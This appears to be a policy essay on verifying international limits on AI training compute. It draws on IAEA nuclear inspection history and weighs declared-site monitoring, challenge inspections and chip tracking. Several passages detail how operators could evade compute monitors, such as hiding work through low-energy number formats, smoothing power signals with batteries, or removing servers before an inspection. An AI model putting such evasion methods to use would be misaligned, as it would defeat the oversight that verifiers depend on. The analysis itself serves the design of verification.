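On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a large square building near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Dair Alzour. American officials said the next spring that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. They had noticed the building earlier in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind outer walls and a roof. They identified it from photographs taken inside the building. Inspectors learned of the reactor only after Israel had destroyed it.

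Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, after clearing the ruins and putting up another building. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria refused to let them return or see three other places they thought were connected to the site. It had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so the inspectors had no right to complementary access, and the agency chose not to demand a special inspection. In 2011 the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

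Much of the rest came out after rebels overthrew Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. Inspectors had taken samples at the three connected sites that year. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), samples from one site contained uranium particles of a kind left by processing ore concentrate, an early step in making reactor fuel. In July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about another site that Syria had never declared. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching one suspected store of Assad's nuclear material for two years. The IAEA has now confirmed a total of about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The IAEA's board closed the case on September 9, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves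 issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

So inspectors did not reach the reactor's fuel until almost nineteen years after the bombing. As in Iraq, they learned the full extent of the program only once the government that built it could no longer resist them. The uranium was also in storage by then, which made it harder to notice than a working plant. A warehouse of unplugged AI chips would be hard to notice for the same reason, though unlike uranium, the chips would lose much of their value over nineteen years.

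### Fordow: a declaration made just in time

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been following the project for years. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials thought Iran had declared it because it had realized the plant had been discovered. Inspectors visited in October and found construction well advanced, but no centrifuges in place.

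Iran had announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old 180-day rule, and it argued that it had declared the plant early under that rule. The IAEA replied that Iran could not return to the rule on its own. Under an agreement on AI computing, a state caught with a half-built data center could make the same excuse unless it had a clear duty to report the project at the planning stage.

### Why the protocol itself has caught so little

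Intelligence services or opposition groups located Natanz, Dair Alzour and Fordow before inspectors went there. An outside lead also brought inspectors to Turquzabad, a district near Tehran where Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran in 2018 of keeping a secret nuclear warehouse. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, recounted in 2025 that inspectors used complementary access in 2019 and 2020 to visit Turquzabad and two other undeclared locations, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Although the inspectors did not discover Turquzabad themselves, they did important work by turning a hostile government's accusation into evidence that the board could act on.

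The protocol was not in operation in any of the three countries when the government built its hidden plant. Syria and North Korea had not accepted it. Iran applied it only from December 2003 to February 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and most estimates put the start of work at Fordow in 2006 or 2007. Because the states with the most to hide did not accept the protocol or stopped applying it, we can learn little from their cases about how well it works in a state bound by it, including whether the right to visit undeclared places is useful only for checking tips.

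The Additional Protocol's requirement to account for all nuclear research led South Korea to disclose its own violation before any inspector found it. The protocol took effect there in February 2004, and in August the government reported that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but some of it was close to weapon grade. The government said it had learned of the experiments while preparing its new declaration.

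Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because they leave out any hidden plants that were never found. Foreign intelligence found all three plants before any of them was producing material for a bomb, but it found the Syrian one only just in time, after about six years of construction. A data center would leave less time for detection. Developers have filled existing buildings with tens of thousands of AI chips within months, and a forbidden training run could start as soon as the chips were working.

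### Where inspectors spend their time

The IAEA still puts most of its fieldwork into declared material. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 places, according to its summary of its safeguards statement. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days on such work in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Over the past decade the IAEA has made roughly one or two hundred complementary accesses a year, or around one field activity in twenty. Many of those visits were to other buildings on declared sites, and inspectors rarely visit places that a state has never mentioned.

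Counting field visits understates the effort of checking that declarations are complete, though, because analysts do much of that work at their desks, comparing declarations with satellite images, trade reports and scientific papers. The cost of these checks is hard to separate out. In 2025 the IAEA estimated that applying the protocol in Iran and monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal would together cost €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions would cover €4.6 million. That is a large sum for one country, since the agency's regular safeguards budget for the whole world is roughly €150 million.

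The agency can give full assurance for only a minority of states. If a state has both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work, it may draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union diplomatic service's response to the IAEA's report for 2025. It had not yet done so for another 63 states with both agreements in force. For most other states under comprehensive safeguards, the agency can vouch only for the material they declared.

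A state that earns the broader conclusion can expect fewer routine inspections. For example, the agency may check used reactor fuel for diversion once a year instead of every three months, because a state would also need a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel, and the agency has looked for one. Searching for hidden sites and monitoring declared ones compete for money in any given year, but confidence that nothing is hidden can later make declared sites cheaper to monitor. An AI agreement would benefit less, because a declared data center can train a forbidden model without any hidden site. Inspectors who had ruled out hidden sites would still have to watch declared data centers closely.

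### Iran since 2021

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have carried out no complementary access there since. They also lost access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) acknowledges that the agency can no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran has. Monitoring those workshops was the closest thing nuclear inspectors had to a chip inventory. Even if inspectors returned to the workshops, they could not restore the count without accounting for more than five years of production they did not see.

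Routine inspections of declared facilities continued until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station, but to none of the damaged ones. Then the United States and Israel attacked again, and all fieldwork stopped. Grossi told the board in June that inspectors had just managed one routine visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026). Murphy (2026) reported on the board's November meeting in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, writing that Bushehr was still the only place inspected in the latest quarter.

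The most worrying gap concerns material that inspectors had already counted. Before the war Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapon grade. The IAEA should check such a stock every month but has not seen it for almost eighteen months. Satellite images show regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored some of its enriched uranium, but the agency cannot tell what the vehicles are doing.

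In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and FDD, a Washington think tank that favors more pressure on Iran, does not expect them to support new penalties there (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of further attack, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and has stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. The agency rejects any such conditions on inspection. But a government whose declared sites have been bombed has an obvious reason not to disclose others. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared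 a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

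## The case for watching declared data centers closely

An operator can train a forbidden model in a declared data center, because many of the chips used to answer users' questions also work for training. The operator loads different software, and the building looks the same from outside. Advocates of close monitoring argue that unwatched declared sites would allow the largest and quickest violations of an agreement on AI computing.

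How quick depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a certain size. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a declared site would reach those limits in roughly the following times:

| Limit on training | 100,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
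| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 2 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 months | 16 years |

An operator could therefore break the strictest limit within a week using a twentieth of a large site's chips. To do the same in secret elsewhere, a state would first need a building, a power supply and several thousand chips that nobody was counting. Iraq's leaders faced a similar problem in August 1990 and turned to their declared reactor fuel because their hidden plants were not ready.

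Most AI chips today have a known owner but no publicly known address, so the claim that most AI computing sits in known facilities is only partly true. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for the largest sites. An agreement could close much of that gap by requiring owners to declare where their chips are.

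### Inspecting the building and its chips

Monitoring can begin before the chips arrive. The IAEA checks nuclear plants against their designs and visits during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also look for power cables that aren't in the plans and backup generators that aren't metered.

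Electricity records could provide another check. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing grid records with readings from meters inside a declared site. If the grid delivers more power than the meters record, the operator may be supplying a hidden hall. The paper leaves this method to future research, and the method would miss a hall with its own generator.

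Once the chips are installed, inspectors count them and test a random sample. Suppose an operator has replaced 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips with dummies. The chance of finding at least one dummy in a sample of *n* chips is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at 300 chips. If the operator has replaced only 100, inspectors would have to test about 3,000 for the same chance. They also need to tell a real chip from a dummy, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving chips identifiers that are hard to fake. A chip registry would list the identifiers inspectors should expect.

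Cameras and gate checks cover the time between counts. Data centers already use security cameras, and inspectors could add their own in tamper-evident cases. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring system, proposes that guards and instruments continuously monitor the perimeter, the people going in and out, the equipment they handle, and the wiring of the monitoring devices. Inspectors would check seals and sensors only occasionally. This division is sensible because someone can carry a chip out in minutes, while inspectors can still find a broken seal at their next visit.

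### Accounting for what the chips did

It is harder to find out what the chips computed, especially without exposing the operator's models. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing a site did, works out how much the declared work required, and asks the operator to explain the difference. One version counts chip-hours, each of which is an hour of work by one chip:

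chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s. At 40 percent utilization, meaning the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If electricity meters show that the chips were busy for 10 million chip-hours, the operator has to explain the other 3.1 million.

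The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. An operator that secretly achieves 50 percent can finish the declared run in 5.6 million chip-hours and use the 1.4 million it saves for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which alone would exceed the strictest proposed limit. The verifier can assume a higher utilization to prevent this, but then an honest operator with inefficient code will have hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators make their code more efficient.

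The verifier also has to check that the declared work took place. It could re-run random parts of a training run on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and see whether the results match. Network taps, devices that record data passing between servers, could add evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator keeps the recorded data and the verifier receives only hashes, short codes computed from it. The verifier can later choose some hashes at random and require the operator to put the matching data into a sealed computer that reveals only an agreed result. If the operator had altered the data, the hashes would no longer match.

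Power readings are attractive because the verifier can take them with its own equipment, without trusting the operator's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how much hidden work such readings could miss. The energy a chip uses is the sum of three parts:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead.

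A meter shows only total energy use. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two depending on which numbers the chip multiplied and where it stored them, even within one number format. A cheat can therefore do the declared work with numbers that take little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In one test, researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. Their theoretical worst case was 116 percent, which can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

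The researchers brought the worst case down to about 6 percent by assuming that the verifier could re-run the declared work and that several other conditions held. One is that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish at an untrusted site. Even 6 percent is a lot at a large data center. The study measured individual chips, but the same share of 100,000 H100s would equal 6,000 chips working full time, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in five days.

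Electrical readings are more promising for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded readings while the chip answered queries and sat idle. Software learned the patterns of these permitted activities and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier systems learned from examples of training, and one detected as little as 43 percent of it when operators disguised it in an unfamiliar way.

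In the H200 test, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training when training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips were doing during those recordings. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before deciding what to investigate.

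A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what such a meter would record, but assumes that the equipment between the chips and the meter doesn't alter the signal. An operator trying to avoid detection could use batteries to smooth the signal.

### What inspectors could do now

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty tools and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

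| Measure | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checks of building plans; visits during construction | Usable now, with the IAEA's practice as a model |
| Hand counts of chips; cameras; gate checks | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records; coarse power readings | Usable now, according to Ansari |
| Recognizing training from electrical readings | Usable with cooperative operators; good laboratory results against some disguises |
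| Network taps; re-running declared work | Designs exist, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread, according to Ansari |

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed regime for the United States and China, is more optimistic, estimating that the necessary verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Equipment that inspectors can attach to existing chips would avoid the wait for new chips to spread, and it would be much cheaper than replacing the existing ones. Four million new H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use.

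States could also start without the missing technology by turning chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors shut down any hardware whose use they cannot verify, then keep checking that it stays off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than working out what running chips are computing, because an idle hall draws little power and gives off little heat. This is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring declared sites technically sufficient. But a state would be much less willing to sign, because it would lose the use of those chips for permitted work.

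### Gathering chips into fewer sites

Some advocates of strict limits want inspectors to have fewer places to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would concentrate AI chips in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten list its threshold for monitoring as 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* would have each government find and move the chips on its territory while international inspectors oversaw the process. Locating large data centers might take days or weeks, but moving the chips would take longer because the receiving sites might need to expand.

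With fewer sites, inspectors would have fewer entrances to guard and could cut off a large share of a country's computing from a few switches. Consolidation would also make violations easier to prove, because after the deadline any large cluster outside the approved sites would be illegal, whatever it was computing. However, an enemy would have fewer targets to hit, which matters to governments that have seen Iran's declared nuclear sites attacked. The proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

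The number of sites matters because round-the-clock inspection takes so much staff time. Keeping two inspectors at each of 100 sites at all times, in three shifts a day, would take about 219,000 inspector-days a year, roughly sixteen times what the IAEA spent in the field in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Many of those hold few or no AI chips, but covering them all this way would take roughly 50 to 200 times the IAEA's field effort.

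Wages would still be small next to the value of the equipment. Two posts staffed around the clock need about ten people, who might cost $2 million a year, while 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each are worth $3 billion. Monitoring devices are likely to cost more than the staff. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target that they cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. For those chips, 1 percent would be $30 million, or $300 per chip. Nobody has shown that designers can meet this target. Baker and colleagues warn that precise accounting may need a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

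### How declared sites can give away hidden ones

A hidden project needs chips, staff and eventually somewhere to use its model, and may get any of these from declared sites. If a count comes up 5,000 chips short, inspectors know roughly how large a cluster the missing chips could form, but not where they are. Staff can provide more specific leads. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. Inspectors who regularly interviewed such teams might notice specialists leaving for jobs that nobody could describe. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers routinely send staff to an office run by the verifier, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. They also expect these methods to weaken as AI takes over more of the work and teams shrink.

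A model trained at a hidden site may also be detected later. A state that wants millions of people to use the model will need many chips, and may have to run it at a declared site. Network taps there could record a large incoming transfer that the operator cannot explain, a discrepancy like the one in North Korea's plutonium samples.

All these clues depend on some contact between the hidden project and the declared sites. If a state had set chips aside before the agreement began, recruited a separate team, and kept the finished model for its intelligence services, inspectors at declared sites would have little to find. But such complete separation is difficult, as Iraq's early work at Tuwaitha shows.

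### The limits of watching what a state declares

Critics object that even perfect knowledge of declared sites provides no direct evidence about undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who think monitoring known chips can work, also write that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

Supporters can answer that a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, which may be the monitoring of declared sites if it is neglected. If operators at those sites can train forbidden models unnoticed, the state has no reason to build a hidden data center, and searching for one wastes money. Supporters can also argue that effort should go where it produces results. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable as the computing needed for a violation falls, whereas inspectors can go on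 checking known chips one by one. They therefore do not conclude that research should concentrate on finding hidden sites, even though they think this is the part of verification most likely to fail.

Their argument holds better for counting chips and switching them off than for compute accounting. If power readings leave 6 percent of a site's work uncertain, that 6 percent could hide more forbidden training runs as the limit falls. Hidden sites also become more dangerous under a low limit. A hidden building with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, by which time the chips would be obsolete, but it could reach 10²⁴ in three days. Inspectors can reasonably put most of their effort into declared sites if the limit is high, but they also need a way to search for hidden ones if it is low.

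## The case for a right to search undeclared places

If inspectors may visit only declared sites, a state that plans to cheat has good reason to do so at an undeclared one. Even if a rival learns where that site is, the state is fairly safe because nobody has the right to inspect it. Advocates of search rights argue that declared sites are where a state is least likely to cheat. They want inspectors to be able to demand entry to any building they have good reason to suspect.

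Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which are visits to a place where someone suspects a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives them a minor role, defining data center inspections as visits to declared data centers and mentioning short-notice visits on suspicion as a last option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, goes further and includes clauses for challenge inspections.

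### Why a rarely used right might deter

A hidden data center has to stay hidden for as long as it runs, and in any year a worker, a supplier or a satellite image may give it away. Without a right of entry, such a lead produces an accusation that the state can deny. If *a* is the yearly chance that a good lead reaches the inspectors, and *c* is the chance that they can confirm it, then

P(exposure within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *a* × *c*)ⁿ.

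To use invented numbers, suppose *a* is 30 percent. If inspectors can enter sites and therefore confirm 80 percent of good leads, the site has a 75 percent chance of being exposed within five years. If they have to stay outside and can confirm only 10 percent, the chance is 14 percent. Even if inspectors make very few visits, the state has to plan for the possibility of one.

The argument is weaker for a short project. At the higher rate, the chance of exposure within two months is under 5 percent, and in two months 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Fitting out the building and collecting the chips would lengthen the period in which the project could be exposed, but a government in a hurry might accept the risk.

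Search rights could also protect a state that is wrongly accused. The MIRI draft would let governments sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, if they had credible evidence of work toward superintelligence. It sets deadlines of hours or days for settling disputes, which the researchers hope is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they act. An inspection could prevent an attack by showing that a suspected data center is an aluminum smelter.

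There is little direct evidence that the threat of an inspection deters cheating. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request challenge inspections since 1997, but none has ever done so. Deterrence alone can't explain this, because even governments that publicly accused other members of cheating didn't request one.

### What New START's inspectors could visit

Wasil and colleagues cite New START's 18 inspections a year as a precedent for inspecting data centers. The treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. The precedent is a good one for declared data centers, but it does not extend to searching undeclared places.

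The two countries kept a database of the locations, numbers and types of their weapons, and inspections confirmed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) divides the 18 inspections into ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at facilities for non-deployed weapons. The same organization counted 35 Russian sites open to inspection. Article XI of the treaty allowed inspections only at these kinds of places and at formerly declared sites. An American inspector who suspected a warehouse outside those categories had no right to enter it.

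Before a New START inspection, the host had to stop moving certain items. Inspectors could then read the identifier of every non-deployed missile that was on the base when those restrictions began, according to the treaty annex published by NTI. Inspectors searching for AI chips would similarly want to stop all movement before counting.

### From a suspicion to a visit

Under the MIRI draft, any member state could request a challenge inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft doesn't define "credible". According to the draft, much of this information would probably come from national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Its protections for whistleblowers are unusually detailed. Members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel documents. Employers could not enforce secrecy contracts against them, and retaliation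 would violate the agreement.

An executive council would then decide by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because each most wants to search the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. A council of two could get a similar result by letting either member order an inspection alone. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would still prevent harassment.

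Under the draft, a suspected state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in once the council had agreed to a request. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country. But the state would often have more than 24 hours' warning. If it sat on the council, it would hear of the request before the vote. If the accuser first used the draft's procedure for settling disputes, the state would have five days to explain itself, giving it six days' warning in all.

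Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. To prevent stalling over approval, the agreement's technical staff would keep lists of people approved in advance. The visits need no new technology, and Ansari rates surprise inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labor.

### What inspectors would check on arrival

The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside declared sites makes the inspectors' task easier. Three eight-chip servers in one undeclared building would prove a violation, and inspectors could count them without seeing any model or data.

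Inspectors would probably start with the power supply. Transformers, incoming cables and generators show how much electricity a building can use, and a warehouse with 10 megawatts of capacity would need an explanation. Nearly all of that electricity would become heat, so the cooling capacity should roughly match the power supply. Rows of racks inside would show that the building was a data center, but it might still be a legal one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI.

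Inspectors therefore have to open racks and identify chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how American officials or auditors could inspect a random sample of exported chips by comparing serial numbers with inventory records, testing whether the equipment works, and looking for altered labels. The paper warns that such inspections can be faked, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. At an undeclared site, a genuine serial number would be especially useful because inspectors could look up in a chip register who was supposed to have that chip.

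The building also needs guarding during the visit, because staff could move chips out of the inspectors' way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers this possibility, as well as chips hidden in secret rooms. To catch staff moving chips, some inspectors would watch the exits of rooms and of the building while others searched.

The host will have secrets unrelated to AI training, particularly if the building belongs to its military. New START let the host cover the warheads on a missile as long as inspectors could see how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A data center operator could similarly switch off screens and cover unrelated equipment while inspectors counted chips.

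*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests another way to protect trade secrets: inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks. That suits a large declared cluster, where inspectors want to know whether anyone has tampered with monitoring equipment. It would work badly at a suspected site. If four racks in a hall of 200 held more than 100 illegal H100s between them, inspectors who opened 20 racks at random would miss all four about 65 percent of the time. They would need to look at least briefly into every rack.

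### What a refusal would mean

The MIRI draft requires countries to grant access, so a refusal would break the agreement. But the draft doesn't specify whether a refusal counts as evidence of hidden chips. The council could respond to a violation with extra monitoring, sanctions or an order to give up AI hardware. Any of these would require consensus, so an accused country with a seat on the council could block them.

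Baker and colleagues suggest a firmer rule, under which refusal would itself be a violation and other states could presume that the refusing state was hiding a more serious one. Some rule of this kind is necessary because a guilty state would otherwise always do better to refuse, since a refusal leaves room for doubt and an inspection might not. But an innocent state might also refuse an inspection to protect a military secret, so the presumption is fair only if the inspectors first offered a way to shield the secret.

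### Whether the chips could leave first

A rough calculation shows how much a state could remove during the notice period. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. The calculation assumes that 20 two-person teams each need half an hour to disconnect and load a server, and that a truck carries 50 servers.

| Hidden H100s | Servers | Total weight | Time to clear | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
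| 100 | 13 | 1.7 tonnes | half an hour | 1 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 16 tonnes | 3 hours | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 163 tonnes | 31 hours | 25 |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,630 tonnes | 13 days | 250 |

With 24 hours' notice, a state could easily remove 1,000 chips from a site, or 10,000 with a few more workers. Removing 100,000 in a day would take more than 500 people and so many trucks that satellite images would almost certainly show them.

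Even a few hours' notice would be too long for the smaller sites, so watching the building matters more than shortening the notice. The draft lets other countries keep the site under surveillance during the 24 hours, and their officials may search people and vehicles as they leave. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors caught a convoy this way because they were already at the gate. Officials who had to fly in would probably arrive after three truckloads of servers had gone. The verifying body would need staff already stationed in each major country, or permission to send a drone as soon as it made a request.

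Removing the servers would leave traces. Transformers, chillers and pipes are much harder to take out, and electricity records might show months of steady demand that ended on the day of the request. But chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that exposed Iran's enrichment work at Kalaye Electric, so an empty hall would show only that someone had run a lot of electronics there. The state could claim it had been mining cryptocurrency and had sold the machines.

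Even after a successful removal, the chips would sit idle until the state had installed them somewhere else with enough power and cooling, which could take weeks or months for a large cluster. Each move would also involve more drivers and technicians, any of whom might disclose it.

### Who tells the inspectors where to look

The main objection to search rights is that inspectors cannot search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Suppose a country has 2,000 of them and one contains an illegal cluster. If inspectors visited 20 at random each year, they would have a 1 percent chance per year of finding it. Their chances would be even lower if the state had put the chips in a factory or a military base.

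Advocates reply that inspectors would use other evidence to choose sites, rather than choosing at random. In the MIRI draft, inspectors follow up on suspicions raised by satellite images, power data, sales records and informants. They might, for example, visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. Baker and colleagues also expect other methods to identify the sites first. They class inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement, because the other methods would not easily detect a site that is underwater or otherwise well hidden, or training spread over many small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections with the checks on monitored sites, not among the tools for detecting hidden facilities.

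This reply is sound, but it implies that inspectors would find almost nothing with a right to search alone. That matches the nuclear record, in which inspectors used complementary access to test Israel's accusation about Turquzabad. The right's value for AI therefore depends on how often good leads turn up, and leads become scarcer as sites get smaller.

The right to search may produce some of those leads. An engineer who reports a secret data center risks prison or worse, and has little reason to take that risk if the government can deny the report and keep inspectors out. Reporting would be more worthwhile if inspectors could visit within a day and the engineer's family were given asylum.

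## The case for tracking every chip from the factory

A state can hide a data center underground and disguise its power supply, but it still needs AI chips, and very few factories can make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI therefore propose that inspectors track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding the data centers that use them. If inspectors can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are used for permitted work, nobody should have enough left over to train a forbidden model in secret.

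### Why follow chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart make this argument in an appendix called "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They expect that developers will be able to train one model across many sites, such as 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Even if that cost 30 percent more than using a single site, a state could afford it. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide each site, but that searching for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

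They also argue that data centers are a poor stand-in for what an agreement would regulate. A government required to list all its medium-sized data centers would have to include those running its classified networks, although most data centers hold no AI chips. Once inside, inspectors would still need to find out whether there were any AI chips and what the chips were doing, so tracking the chips from the start might be simpler.

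The argument relies most on the supply chain being narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips. More plants have opened since their 2024 count, but even 40 would be far fewer than the tens of thousands of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten point to other bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

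Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data center construction as well as chips. They think focusing on data centers may be enough for a government regulating its own companies, but not for one checking on a rival state.

### Balancing the accounts

A chip inventory comes down to one sum:

unaccounted-for chips = chips produced − chips verified destroyed − chips located.

Suppose factories have made 10 million chips, and inspectors have located 9.5 million and watched another 400,000 being destroyed. That leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. The IAEA does similar bookkeeping for uranium, but chips are easier to count because each is a separate object that can carry its own serial number.

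The estimated number of missing chips is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it greatly. If records show that factories made 10 million chips, and inspectors can't account for 100,000 of them, a 1 percent undercount of production would mean that 200,000 are missing. If a state hides both the chips and their production, the accounts will show no chips missing.

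### From wafer to scrap

In the past, a company that wanted to be sure of its chips might have staff watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse, and it would be hard to do for millions of chips. An agreement would instead need a chain of custody, in which each company records what it receives and passes on, and inspectors compare the records.

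| Step | What the records should show | What could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Silicon wafers used, working chips, scrap | Working chips reported as scrap; unreported production runs |
| Packaging | Processors and memory received; finished chips with their identifiers | Processors sent to an unlisted packaging plant |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which server | Spares and chips that supposedly failed testing |
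| Sale and shipping | Buyer, route, seals, arrival | Crates diverted on the way; buyers acting for someone else |
| Installation | Building, rack and identifiers | Real chips replaced with dummies |
| Resale | New owner and new location | Private sales; equipment of bankrupt companies |
| Repair | Chips sent out and chips returned | "Broken" chips that someone repairs and keeps |
| Destruction | Identifiers and a witnessed certificate | Working chips swapped for dead ones |

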